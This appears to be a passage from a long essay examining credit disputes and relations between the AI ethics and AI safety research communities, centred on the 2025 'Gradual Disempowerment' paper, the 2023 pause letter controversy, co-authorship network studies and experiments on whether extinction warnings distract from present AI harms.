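Many scholars nevertheless treat the rejection of determinism as settled. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), a study of posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, says in one sentence that STS has long rejected it. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), about research on search technology, adds a political objection. It describes a widespread belief in computing that an AI-dominated future is inevitable, warns that people who accept this only try to moderate or delay the harm, and urges them to choose the future they want instead.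 This objection has less force against the 2025 paper, which called for intervention rather than resignation.

A critic who says both that STS described gradual disempowerment first and that STS has shown it to be wrong needs to say which scholars they mean. Ellul has a good claim to have described drift and competitive pressure first, but the constructivists who followed Pinch and Bijker opposed the argument, so they can hardly take credit for it.

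The two complaints are compatible if the critic distinguishes between these scholars. Ellul and Winner described much of the process, later STS scholars criticised that kind of account, and Kulveit and his co-authors could have learned from both. This complaint is stronger than a demand for credit because it identifies something the paper could have done better. Dafoe had already answered part of the criticism by limiting his claim mainly to large-scale competition between serious rivals. Armies and export industries face such competition, but schools and welfare offices usually don't. To explain why schools and welfare offices would also replace people, Kulveit and his co-authors would have needed a second cause, such as the wish to save money that Bovens and Zouridis's Dutch agencies illustrate.

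## Public disputes over credit, 2023 to 2026

Hardly anyone has accused Kulveit and colleagues in print of taking ideas from AI ethics or science and technology studies (STS) without credit. The best-documented quarrels between AI ethics and AI safety researchers date from 2023, before Kulveit and colleagues' paper existed, and were about large language models and machines more intelligent than people. These quarrels help explain why an AI ethics researcher might see a missing citation in 2025 as another slight.

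### The pause letter

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". The title refers to programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. The paper warned that large language models absorb prejudice from their training data, use a great deal of energy, and write so fluently that readers imagine a mind behind the text. Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with her co-author Margaret Mitchell. Gebru lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper. Google said she had resigned, and she said Google had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021.

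In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned mainly with catastrophic risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter began by claiming that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks to society, and cited 12 works in a footnote to support this. The list was alphabetical, with "Stochastic Parrots" first and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* second.

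The paper had warned against thinking of language models in that way, so this was an odd use of it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said it was unclear which systems would count as more powerful than GPT-4. She also said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters, who included Elon Musk's foundation. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

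Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" replied on 31 March 2023 in a joint statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute she had founded after leaving Google. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations and pointed out that they had proposed them in 2021, including a system of marks to help people tell synthetic images and text from real ones. This is an ordinary claim to priority, and it seems fair. The letter had credited them with a view they rejected but not with this proposal.

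Most of the reply is about priorities. Its authors objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted from underpaid workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They also objected to the letter's suggestion that society needed time to adapt, because they thought companies had chosen to race for profit and governments could make them choose differently.

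Both documents touch on parts of the later argument about gradual disempowerment. The letter asks whether people should automate away all jobs and risk losing control of civilisation, and the reply describes companies that are rapidly centralising power. Neither side claimed to have raised those concerns first.

### Hinton, Gebru and Whittaker

A month later Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google and began warning that machines might soon surpass people and destroy them. Fortune (2023) reported on 3 May that Mitchell was upset he had not spoken out during his decade in a powerful position at Google, especially after Gebru lost her job.

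Hinton had meanwhile told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Meredith Whittaker responded that week in a Fast Company interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. While at Google, she had organised staff against a contract to build machine vision for American military drones. She says the company forced her out in 2019, though Google says she chose to leave. She called Hinton's round of interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" and said she had not seen him support her or the others when it might have helped.

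Whittaker argued that employees can raise concerns effectively only if it is safe to do so, and that a senior researcher who stays silent while his employer punishes critics helps to make criticism dangerous. She also objected to the word "existential". The harms that Gebru studied fall mostly on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs, and Whittaker thought a rich investor in AI companies could call them less than existential because they did not threaten his own existence. She said that those who had warned earliest and most concretely were mostly women, particularly women of colour, and that people had found them easy to ignore. Journalists often call Hinton the "Godfather of AI", and she described the public's reaction to him as "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true".

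Hinton did not respond to Fast Company's request for comment. He may have meant only that everyone dying would be worse than some people being treated unfairly. That is true, but the comparison also depends on how likely each is, and the harms Gebru described were already happening. He and Gebru had warned of different things, so neither could have had priority over the other in Merton's sense. Whittaker was complaining about who gets a hearing and who suffers for speaking up.

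In the same interview, Whittaker said she had turned to labour organising because employees who withhold their work together have a great deal of power, since a company cannot function without people. This is close to the premise of implicit alignment, a term Kulveit and colleagues introduced two years later. But she did not consider what would happen if a company could function without people, and she thought people could always unplug the servers.

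The complaint reached a wider public that summer through a magazine profile, *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (Rolling Stone India, 14 August 2023). It opens with Gebru, who was born in Ethiopia, studied at Stanford and found almost no other Black people at AI conferences. By then she had a long record of warnings. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini had shown that commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph were wrong up to 35% of the time for dark-skinned women and less than 1% of the time for light-skinned men. The "us" in the title is the public, which had paid little attention to such findings. AI safety researchers were only a small part of that public.

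### A complaint about the whole field

In 2024 the internet-studies journal *First Monday* published a special issue on AI and power. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, had collected papers that were having trouble finding a publisher. Hendrix (2024) interviewed four of the issue's contributors in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. According to Metcalf, earlier reviewers had often discouraged the writers from naming power or found them too negative about their own community. So these writers felt ignored by computer science in general, not only by people worried about superintelligence.

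Shazeda Ahmed, who had studied the AI safety community's habits and funding, described it as small, closely connected and unusually good at reaching journalists and governments. Some computer science professors had accepted grants that freed them from teaching, without asking what the donors believed. She and her colleagues had also seen people on web forums advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of the funding.

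Émile Torres, a philosopher who worked on AI safety before becoming one of its harshest critics, came closest to complaining about citation. Torres said that the movement's writing about the future contained almost nothing from Indigenous, Islamic, feminist or disabled people's perspectives. This complaint cannot be about *Gradual Disempowerment*, because Hendrix published the conversation on 5 May 2024, almost nine months before the paper appeared. Torres was also describing visions of space colonies and digital minds, which have little in common with a paper about taxes, wages and officials.

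### What critics said about the 2025 paper

AI safety researchers argued about the paper at length online in early 2025, mostly over whether it was right. Several people mentioned earlier versions of the idea, but these tended to come from within AI safety, such as Dan Hendrycks's work on natural selection among AI systems.

One reader came close to raising the issue of credit. He agreed with the argument but thought it overlooked that bureaucracies and corporations had been taking power from people long before AI. One of the paper's authors replied that the group had discussed this for hours, and argued that bureaucracies had always been limited by what human staff could think of and were willing to carry out, a limit AI would remove. The reply suggests that the authors knew the general idea and believed they had gone beyond it, but it does not show whether they knew of Ellul or Winner.

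Another reader noticed that Kulveit and colleagues had misdescribed a source. In section 7.3, they summarise Christiano's post as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. But in one of Christiano's two scenarios many AI systems fail at once, and the passage they quote from him mentions "sudden breakdowns". The error is small, and unfamiliarity with another field does not explain it, because their own community knows Christiano well.

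In the same section, Kulveit and colleagues give other AI safety researchers plenty of credit. They quote Critch and Russell's description of a gradual handover of control, driven by competition between institutions, and say that it "matches ours".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did not complain about priority, although he had already been writing about what he called the "Phase 2" problem. In the first phase, developers get AI systems to do what their users want. In the second, people have to stay in control of a world where AI does almost everything better than they do. He hoped the paper's more formal version would succeed where his own had not. A blogger who mainly wants to spread a warning may care less about getting credit for it than the scientists Merton studied did.

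Academic criticism specifically of the paper has mostly been about its quality. Jedlička says it uses the social sciences superficially. He also introduces gradual scenarios as a "new class" that has recently emerged, although he knew at least one of the older books, Winner's *Autonomous Technology*, which he cites in the same article.

The complaints came from different people and were about an open letter, a CNN interview and a whole research field, so they do not amount to a campaign against one paper. To make a serious charge of missing credit, a critic would have to compare passages from the 2025 paper with passages from earlier books, and no critic seems to have published such a comparison. Someone may have made a sharper accusation in a lecture or on social media.

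### Whose warnings people hear

Critics could fairly make three complaints about the 2025 paper: it erases the people who came earlier, it is poor scholarship, and it wastes effort by ignoring known remedies. Each needs different evidence, and a critic can be right about one and wrong about the others.

The argument that AI ethics researchers were erased is strongest when it describes a pattern that lasts for years. Researchers with little power identify a harm and lose their jobs over it. Later, famous men warn of something larger, and ministers invite them to meetings. The attention brings these men grants and influence over new laws, so the researchers who spoke first fall further behind. When later work doesn't cite those researchers, readers are also less likely to regard them as experts.

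Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, provides the first large set of figures on the dispute. Silva used a language model to help classify 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, overtaking ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none makes it central. Harms that affect society directly are mentioned in 11% of safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva argues that AI safety came to overshadow AI ethics through money and political influence.

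These figures show that AI safety researchers have largely ignored race, but so have other machine learning researchers. The study found 254 papers that focus on race, and 55% of those appeared at three ethics conferences that published just 2.5% of all the papers. The other 114 or so were among roughly 67,600 papers published elsewhere, or about one in 600. At that rate, three or four of the safety papers would focus on race, but none did. That difference is too small to show that safety researchers neglect race much more than their colleagues do.

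The study also measures what papers are about, not whom they cite. A researcher testing whether a model will give out instructions for a weapon may have no reason to discuss race. A better test of erasure would be to compare papers on the same subject and see whether they cite equally relevant work less often when women or people of colour wrote it.

"Gradual Disempowerment", the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, is a poor example of the pattern of erasure. It omits Zuboff, Eubanks and Citron, but it also omits Ellul, Mumford, Weizenbaum and Winner, and it cites Kasirzadeh and Hildebrandt. Of the people it omits, Ellul, Mumford and Zuboff have the best claims to have anticipated it, and all three were famous writers. The charge of erasure has good support in the events of 2023, particularly in how differently the press received Hinton and Gebru, but the paper's bibliography is not enough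 evidence to extend the charge to Kulveit and colleagues.

### Was it poor scholarship?

Kulveit and colleagues wrote about the economy, culture and the state, and said that the problem called for several disciplines. A critic can reasonably expect them to have looked for earlier books on how societies lose control of technology. They would have found Winner quickly, because Dafoe discusses him in an article they cite.

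This charge is partly right. "Gradual Disempowerment" omits Zuboff, which is hard to defend, and its authors would have noticed how heavily their argument relies on competition if they had read constructivist research. The paper's error about Christiano is a smaller fault. But its authors did not read only AI safety writing, since well over half of their references come from other fields.

Torres's broader complaint is about missing perspectives, and citing more European and American sociology would not answer it. The 2025 paper treats "humanity" as one group that has had influence and could lose it. But many people have had very little influence over the states and markets they live under, and a history written from their perspective might describe disempowerment as something that has already happened to them. Kulveit and colleagues write that existing institutions are not just, but say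 little about how the process might differ for people who start with less influence.

### Remedies people already knew

Ahmed told Hendrix that when policymakers listen to people with speculative worries, they lose time for problems that "have had many solutions pitched", solutions that governments could test. Burrell, whose paper in the special issue was about machines replacing people's power to make decisions for themselves, listed several such solutions. Designers could find out what users need before building anything. Agencies could consult the people a system will affect, or give anyone who objects to an automated decision the right to have a person review it. Governments could forbid automated decisions in some areas.

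This charge holds against the 2025 paper only if the older research contains something that would have improved the paper's proposals. In Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, those proposals include a progressive tax on AI revenue, limits on AI systems owning assets, faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that speak for people who cannot keep up. They also include rules requiring human oversight of important decisions.

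The older research has most to offer on the proposal for human oversight. Bainbridge in 1983 and Green in 2021 had already explained why such oversight often fails. Mowshowitz raised the same objection in 2025, apparently without drawing on either of them. He asked what use an overseer would be if he knew he could not judge the decision and would probably lose his job for slowing things down. The best evidence for the charge of wasted effort is that an intelligent reader was repeating work psychologists had done more than forty years earlier.

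The same research is awkward for Burrell, though, because she recommended review by a person as one remedy. Another was to involve communities in designing a system. Metcalf said such methods work best in a particular neighbourhood or city, and that he and his co-authors had no solution for doing this with a model that people use all over the world. Citron's audit trails and Green's demand for a written justification would help in a benefits office. But none of these remedies addresses what a government should do if it expects a rival to gain an advantage by automating faster.

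Kulveit and colleagues would have avoided relying on one weak proposal, and found better ones for public offices, if they had drawn on the older literature. It would have helped them much less with competition between states and companies, which is their main worry.

### What the 2025 authors could answer

Since hardly anyone has published the charge, the authors have had little reason to publish a defence, but several replies are available to them.

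The Gradual Disempowerment authors could say that they reached the idea independently, and the record supports this fairly well. In 2020, David Krueger described a machine economy that no longer needed people, and section 7.3 traces the argument back through Critch and Russell to Christiano. The idea therefore did not need to come from AI ethics or STS. Even if the authors did not borrow it, they were still responsible for looking for earlier work before they published.

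AI safety researchers could also say that AI ethics writers had made a different claim. "Stochastic Parrots" holds people and corporations responsible for the harms of AI and objects to language that attributes a will to machines. Neff and Zuboff describe companies gaining power over the public. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the owners of those companies may lose control as well. It would misrepresent Gebru or Neff to call them early supporters of that view.

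But this reply depends on the least convincing step in the 2025 argument, that shareholders and politicians would lose control even to AI systems that obeyed them. In the online discussion, several AI safety researchers doubted this and expected a few people to end up with nearly all the power. If they are right, gradual disempowerment is only a forecast of extreme inequality. AI ethics researchers had been describing the early stages of that for a decade, so "Gradual Disempowerment" would owe them more credit.

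Limited space is a weak excuse, since even the pause letter had 12 references in a footnote. But the letter's use of "Stochastic Parrots" shows that a reference can be of little value to the people it names.

The remaining reply is the countercharge that AI ethics writers ignore what AI safety researchers have written about structural harm. The response to the pause letter gives this some support. It treated the letter as a fantasy about digital minds, although the letter's footnote included a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how existing AI could add to existential risk. Christiano's post on slow catastrophe had also been public for four years by then.

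Three more recent texts give mixed support to the countercharge. Neff's essay of January 2025 fits it well, since she criticises the AI safety agenda without citing any AI safety researcher. Kasirzadeh's paper, published in a journal the same year, contradicts it, because she takes existential risk seriously and builds on earlier work about it. Silva falls between the two, having classified more than two thousand safety papers, but only from conferences. Christiano's argument was a forum post and *TASRA* was a preprint, so a survey of conference papers would miss the safety writing most concerned with slow harm to society. Three texts are too few to establish a habit, but they do show that neither community can claim to have read the other carefully.

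### What a citation is for

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what citations are for. Some people think they are for acknowledging work that an author has used. By that standard, Kulveit and colleagues have no known obligation to cite more of AI ethics or STS than they already do, because nobody has shown that they drew on any other works from those fields.

Others expect citations to show readers what is new, which is also the usual standard in universities. The paper does less well by this standard. A reader who had never heard of Zuboff would think that nobody, except perhaps in AI safety, had connected companies' indifference to the public with their shrinking need for workers and customers, a misunderstanding that one sentence would have corrected.

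Whittaker and Silva have a broader concern about whose knowledge a field treats as knowledge. If citations are meant to help with that, authors should look for overlooked researchers, even those whose arguments overlap only slightly with their own. Kulveit and colleagues plainly did not write their bibliography with this aim. Whether they should have is a question about fairness in research, which comparing texts or counting references cannot answer.

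## Whether the dispute changed relations between the two communities

Citations alone cannot show whether the argument over credit brought AI ethics and AI safety researchers closer or drove them apart, because researchers can cite one another without ever speaking, or work together for years and cite little of each other's work. Answering the question requires some measure of how separate the two communities already were and evidence of what changed after January 2025.

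### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started from 102,329 papers that twelve computing conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers containing at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". Many were irrelevant, so they had a language model discard any whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

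Roytburg and Miller also used the search terms to sort papers by community. A paper with only safety terms counted as pure safety, one with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. They labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers, and linked any two authors who had written a paper together. They excluded authors with only one paper in the collection, which left 4,564.

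Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of co-author links join two people from the same community. They use this share to measure homophily, the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves. With two groups of similar size, choosing co-authors at random would give about 50%.

Some clustering can arise by chance, so the researchers compared the real network with two null models, which are artificial networks without the pattern being tested. The first kept every link but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The second kept each author's number of links but connected people at random. After about 1,000 runs of each, the researchers concluded that chance could not plausibly explain the result.

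The separation is therefore real, but the 83.1% is easy to misread because 51% of the authors were classed as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within their own community. All three percentages are exactly consistent with a network of only two groups, in which about 47 of every 100 links are within safety, 36 are within ethics and 17 are between them. The calculation therefore probably either left out the mixed authors or assigned each to the nearer side. If it left them out, the 83.1% describes only the half of researchers who had stayed on one side.

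Their abstract also says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, but in the paper's results this figure refers to authors. A chain of co-authors can connect two people who have never worked together, and 88.1% of the shortest chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. The table compares this share with the null models.

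| Measure | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains passing through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Chains passing through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Safety–ethics pairs with a chain of five steps or fewer | 16.9% | 21.5% | Not given |

Even when the labels mean nothing, the top 5% of authors carry 86.4% of the chains. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from the normal structure of co-author networks, in which a few senior people have many collaborators, rather than from the division between safety and ethics. Homophily rose to 90.7% when Roytburg and Miller removed the top 400 authors, which is better evidence that well-connected people connect the two sides.

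Five steps or fewer separate 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. Surprisingly, the figure for ethics researchers is slightly lower than the 16.9% for pairs from different communities. AI ethics is loosely connected, so the description of a tight camp fits AI safety better.

Sorting by vocabulary has another problem when the subject is gradual disempowerment. "Existential risk" is on the safety list, while "job automation" and "economic displacement" are on the ethics list, so a paper about machines taking over the economy could count as mixed even if its authors had never read any AI ethics research.

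None of this can show an effect of the 2025 dispute. Roytburg and Miller combine six years of co-authorship into a single network and leave out preprints and the 2025 proceedings of two large conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. Kulveit and colleagues published their argument as a preprint and then as an ICML 2025 paper, so it is missing from the data. Co-authorship also does not show whether researchers read each other's work. Roytburg and Miller chose it because they considered citations a noisier sign of contact, but a dispute about credit would most likely affect citations first.

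### Converging words, separate institutions

Another study suggests that the two literatures are becoming more alike. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers, many of them from the websites of research groups and companies. They used software to represent the meaning of each paper's title and abstract as a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity rose over the years, mostly because safety papers became more like the typical ethics paper.

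They warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform. Both communities also now study large language models, which would give them a shared vocabulary even if neither had learned from the other. The collection ends on 9 July 2025, less than six months after the preprint of "Gradual Disempowerment", so it too mostly describes the years before the paper.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of handling the tension:

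- Radical confrontation, in which people try to discredit the other side.
- Disengagement, in which they avoid the disagreement and often call this neutrality.
- Compartmentalised coexistence, in which they share conferences and committees but pursue separate agendas.
- Critical bridging, in which they set out their disagreements and work together on particular problems.

They favour critical bridging and observe that coexistence encourages people to "rediscover" ideas from the other field without citing them. If so, the 2025 credit dispute was more likely a result of the communities' separation than a cause of it.

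Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues described one reason why a newcomer to AI safety might never encounter the AI ethics literature. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the 2024 *First Monday* issue on AI and power, identifies four ways in which the community develops and spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Only research papers necessarily include a reference list, and many of them are preprints, which don't require peer review. A reviewer from sociology might have asked Kulveit and colleagues about Winner or Zuboff, but a forum reader who had learned from the same posts as they had probably would not. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk escaped the burdens of academia but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

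But "AI safety" does not always mean this community. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, nearly all peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, and only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues a long tradition of engineering safety, and that presenting it mainly as a campaign against extinction drives away people who could contribute.

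They searched for the words "safe", "robust" and "align", which also appear in a great deal of ordinary engineering research. They left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the argument about catastrophe takes place. The review shows that many engineers do safety research without belonging to the community that quarrelled with AI ethics, but not that this community is broader than its critics think.

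Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine an even wider definition, which counts as AI safety any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Most AI ethics research would then be AI safety research, and the division would disappear, at least in name. But they acknowledge that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations usually talk about their field.

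### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

AI ethics researchers have often complained that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes. If that is true, the warnings damage AI ethics work even when AI safety researchers are polite and cite it often.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All of them then rated what AI might do. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the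 number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe, 1–5 | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |

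The headlines made people slightly more worried about catastrophe, but mostly did not make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The exception was a 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found no such fall. In every group, participants thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe and more likely to do so.

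This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that a person who hears about extinction stops caring about discrimination. But participants could rate both worries highly, whereas a foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on both problems. The experiments also tested members of the public rather than ministers, editors or donors. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

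Philosophers have questioned the institutional version of the complaint as well. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) says this version requires talk of existential risk to cause something, such as more hype and investment, that in turn draws effort away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, in which the success of ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. This weakens the complaint but does not refute it, since a minister with little time could still spend it on existential risk instead of present harms.

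### Contact since January 2025

David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the January 2025 paper with two others, organised a workshop that July (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). Its subject was how to protect human interests after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at almost any mental task. The announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, listed political theory, economics, history and several technical fields that the workshop would build on. Like the list of disciplines in the January paper, it mentioned neither AI ethics nor STS.

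Afterwards Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto that people from different disciplines had to meet because nobody had yet described a plausible course of events in which AGI arrives and human interests still count. The next workshop took place alongside NeurIPS in San Diego in December 2025. The organisers' *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* lists 12 planned speakers, two of them tentative.

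That list does include people who have worked on AI ethics. Two of the planned speakers, Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, had helped write the widely used list of language models' ethical and social risks. A third, Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, had measured discrimination in decisions made by language models. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter in 2023, was to speak at the same event. The speaker list does not include Gebru, Bender, Mitchell or Whittaker, nor anyone known mainly for work in STS. It does not show whether the organisers had invited any of them, or whether they would have come.

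The terms of the invitation may matter more than the names. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* asked participants to assume that AI will eventually transform society and that people will be able to control it. The second assumption excludes rogue AI, the subject that most divided the communities, and leaves questions about who owns the technology and who benefits, which AI ethics researchers have worked on for years. But many of them reject the first assumption as company marketing, and might reasonably decline to attend if they had to accept it before speaking.

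Duvenaud has also taken the argument to people who work on AI and democracy, who don't fit neatly into either community. He appears as a guest discussing gradual disempowerment in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Supercooperation: The Future of AI for Democracy' Workshop Takeaways*. The participants also voted on 33 statements, and agreed most widely that most current AI tools for cooperation would fail once they met real political incentives. This is close to what Winner and Neff had said about technical remedies for political problems, although the vote doesn't show that any participant had read them.

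Joint papers, such as the 2025 paper that Duvenaud and Kasirzadeh helped to write, are a stronger sign of contact than shared platforms. Kasirzadeh also wrote both reviews with Gyevnár, was due to speak in San Diego, and published a comment on stories about AI with Gilardi in 2024. Much of the visible contact around this subject therefore depends on one philosopher. If she moved to other work, the two communities might look considerably further apart.

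The most formal attempt to unite the two communities is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose president, Stuart Russell, wrote *TASRA* with Critch. It held its first conference in Paris in early February 2025, little more than a week after the preprint of "Gradual Disempowerment" appeared, so the founders must have planned it earlier and for other reasons. In a study published in the proceedings of the second conference, in 2026, Roytburg and Miller praised the association but pointed out that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics into separate tracks. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's terms, this arrangement is closer to coexistence than to bridging.

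Public statements have moved in a similar direction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Besides extinction, the statement mentions economic obsolescence, disempowerment and the loss of civil liberties, so it covers more of AI ethics researchers' concerns than the 2023 pause letter did. Signatures from people who had rejected the pause letter, or their help in drafting the new statement, would be better evidence that relations had changed, because a list of concerns is easy to widen.

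### Signs of continued hostility

The quarrel did not end. *AI Safety for Everyone* describes a "divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere" in a footnote, and a year later the same two researchers wrote that relations had become more contentious over the previous few years. In May 2025 Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, a book that treats people who fear superintelligence and people who promise it as part of the same hype. In 2026 Silva complained that AI safety had overshadowed AI ethics, another sign that the resentment has lasted.

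The two sides could agree on a finding and still argue over how it was worded. When Hoes announced on social media that existential risk did not distract from immediate harms, she called the risk "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, accepted her finding as proof that the complaint about distraction was false, but called her wording "beyond obnoxious and totally inappropriate".

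AI safety writers have not all moved towards present harms either. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about human extinction rather than harms such as discrimination in hiring. Two months later, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise the public for long. They argued, partly from a test of messages with 1,063 people, that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health.

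Campaigners for AI safety therefore have a practical reason to take up AI ethics issues, even if their views have not changed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people may invoke the other community's concerns as cover while keeping their own priorities. AI ethics researchers who already feel that others took their ideas without credit could easily see such campaigns as another example of this.

### Older causes

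Most of the hostility has causes that are older than "Gradual Disempowerment" and have little to do with citations. Money is one of them. Ahmed told Hendrix that she began her research in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was paying for AI safety work through his FTX Future Fund. She and her co-authors wondered whether the AI safety community would last another year. FTX collapsed that November, and by 2024 she thought the community was bigger than ever. Metcalf complained in the same conversation that groups close to effective altruism were spending $10 million a year on fellowships that place people in the US Congress.

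*A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post that traces the field's funding and publications, claims that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and the European Union set up or paid for safety research. If so, the change could improve or worsen relations between the two communities, independently of the credit dispute. AI ethics researchers may find a public institute easier to work with than a billionaire's foundation, or they may conclude that governments have sided with AI safety.

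Ideology matters at least as much. Torres and Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the conversation with Hendrix, Torres argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of these movements, and that the profit motive explains at most half of why such companies exist. By that account, AI safety and the companies its researchers warn about share an origin. Such critics may decline to offer a rival vision of the future when asked for one. Burrell said "we're not playing that game", because she wants engineers to solve particular problems, as they traditionally have.

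Better citation would not settle this disagreement. Even if Kulveit and colleagues had cited Ellul, Winner, Zuboff and Eubanks, Torres would still think they worked within a mistaken picture of the future. Nor would it settle the dispute over attention, because the people who objected to the coverage of Hinton in 2023 were complaining about journalists and governments, not citations.

Efforts to reconcile the communities also predate the dispute. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) offered what they called a bridge between research on present harms and research on existential risk. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis followed in January 2024, and Hoes and Gilardi had finished their experiments by that summer. Much of the work was already under way, so the papers from 2025 and 2026 do not show that the dispute inspired a wave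 of reconciliation.

The dispute over credit is unlikely to have had a large public effect, because so few people have made the charge in print. It may have influenced private decisions, such as whom a researcher invites or which review request a professor refuses. Kulveit and colleagues cited Kasirzadeh, and Duvenaud was working with her within the year. The credit may have made it easier to work together, but more likely they had the same interests from the start. Her case also doesn't show how the people Kulveit and colleagues left out responded.

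### Data that would show an effect

The most direct test would compare how often the two communities cited each other before and after January 2025. Researchers would first have to assign people to a community based on what they published before that date. If they instead sorted papers by vocabulary, as Roytburg and Miller did, a safety researcher who started writing about job losses would appear to have switched communities.

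The count would also have to allow for growth. Silva found that safety papers had overtaken ethics papers at the leading conferences, so there is more safety research to cite each year. One way to correct for this is to divide two shares:

R = (ethics works as a share of what safety authors cite from the two fields) ÷ (ethics works as a share of everything the two fields have published)

An R of 1 would mean that safety authors cite ethics research in proportion to its share of the two fields' published work. Suppose ethics has produced half of that work and receives 5% of safety authors' references to the two fields. R is then 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1. If ethics later makes up a quarter of the work and still receives 5% of the references, R doubles to 0.2. The raw percentage would not change, although safety authors would be citing ethics research twice as often relative to the amount available.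 The same calculation in reverse would show whether ethics authors had begun to read the safety literature.

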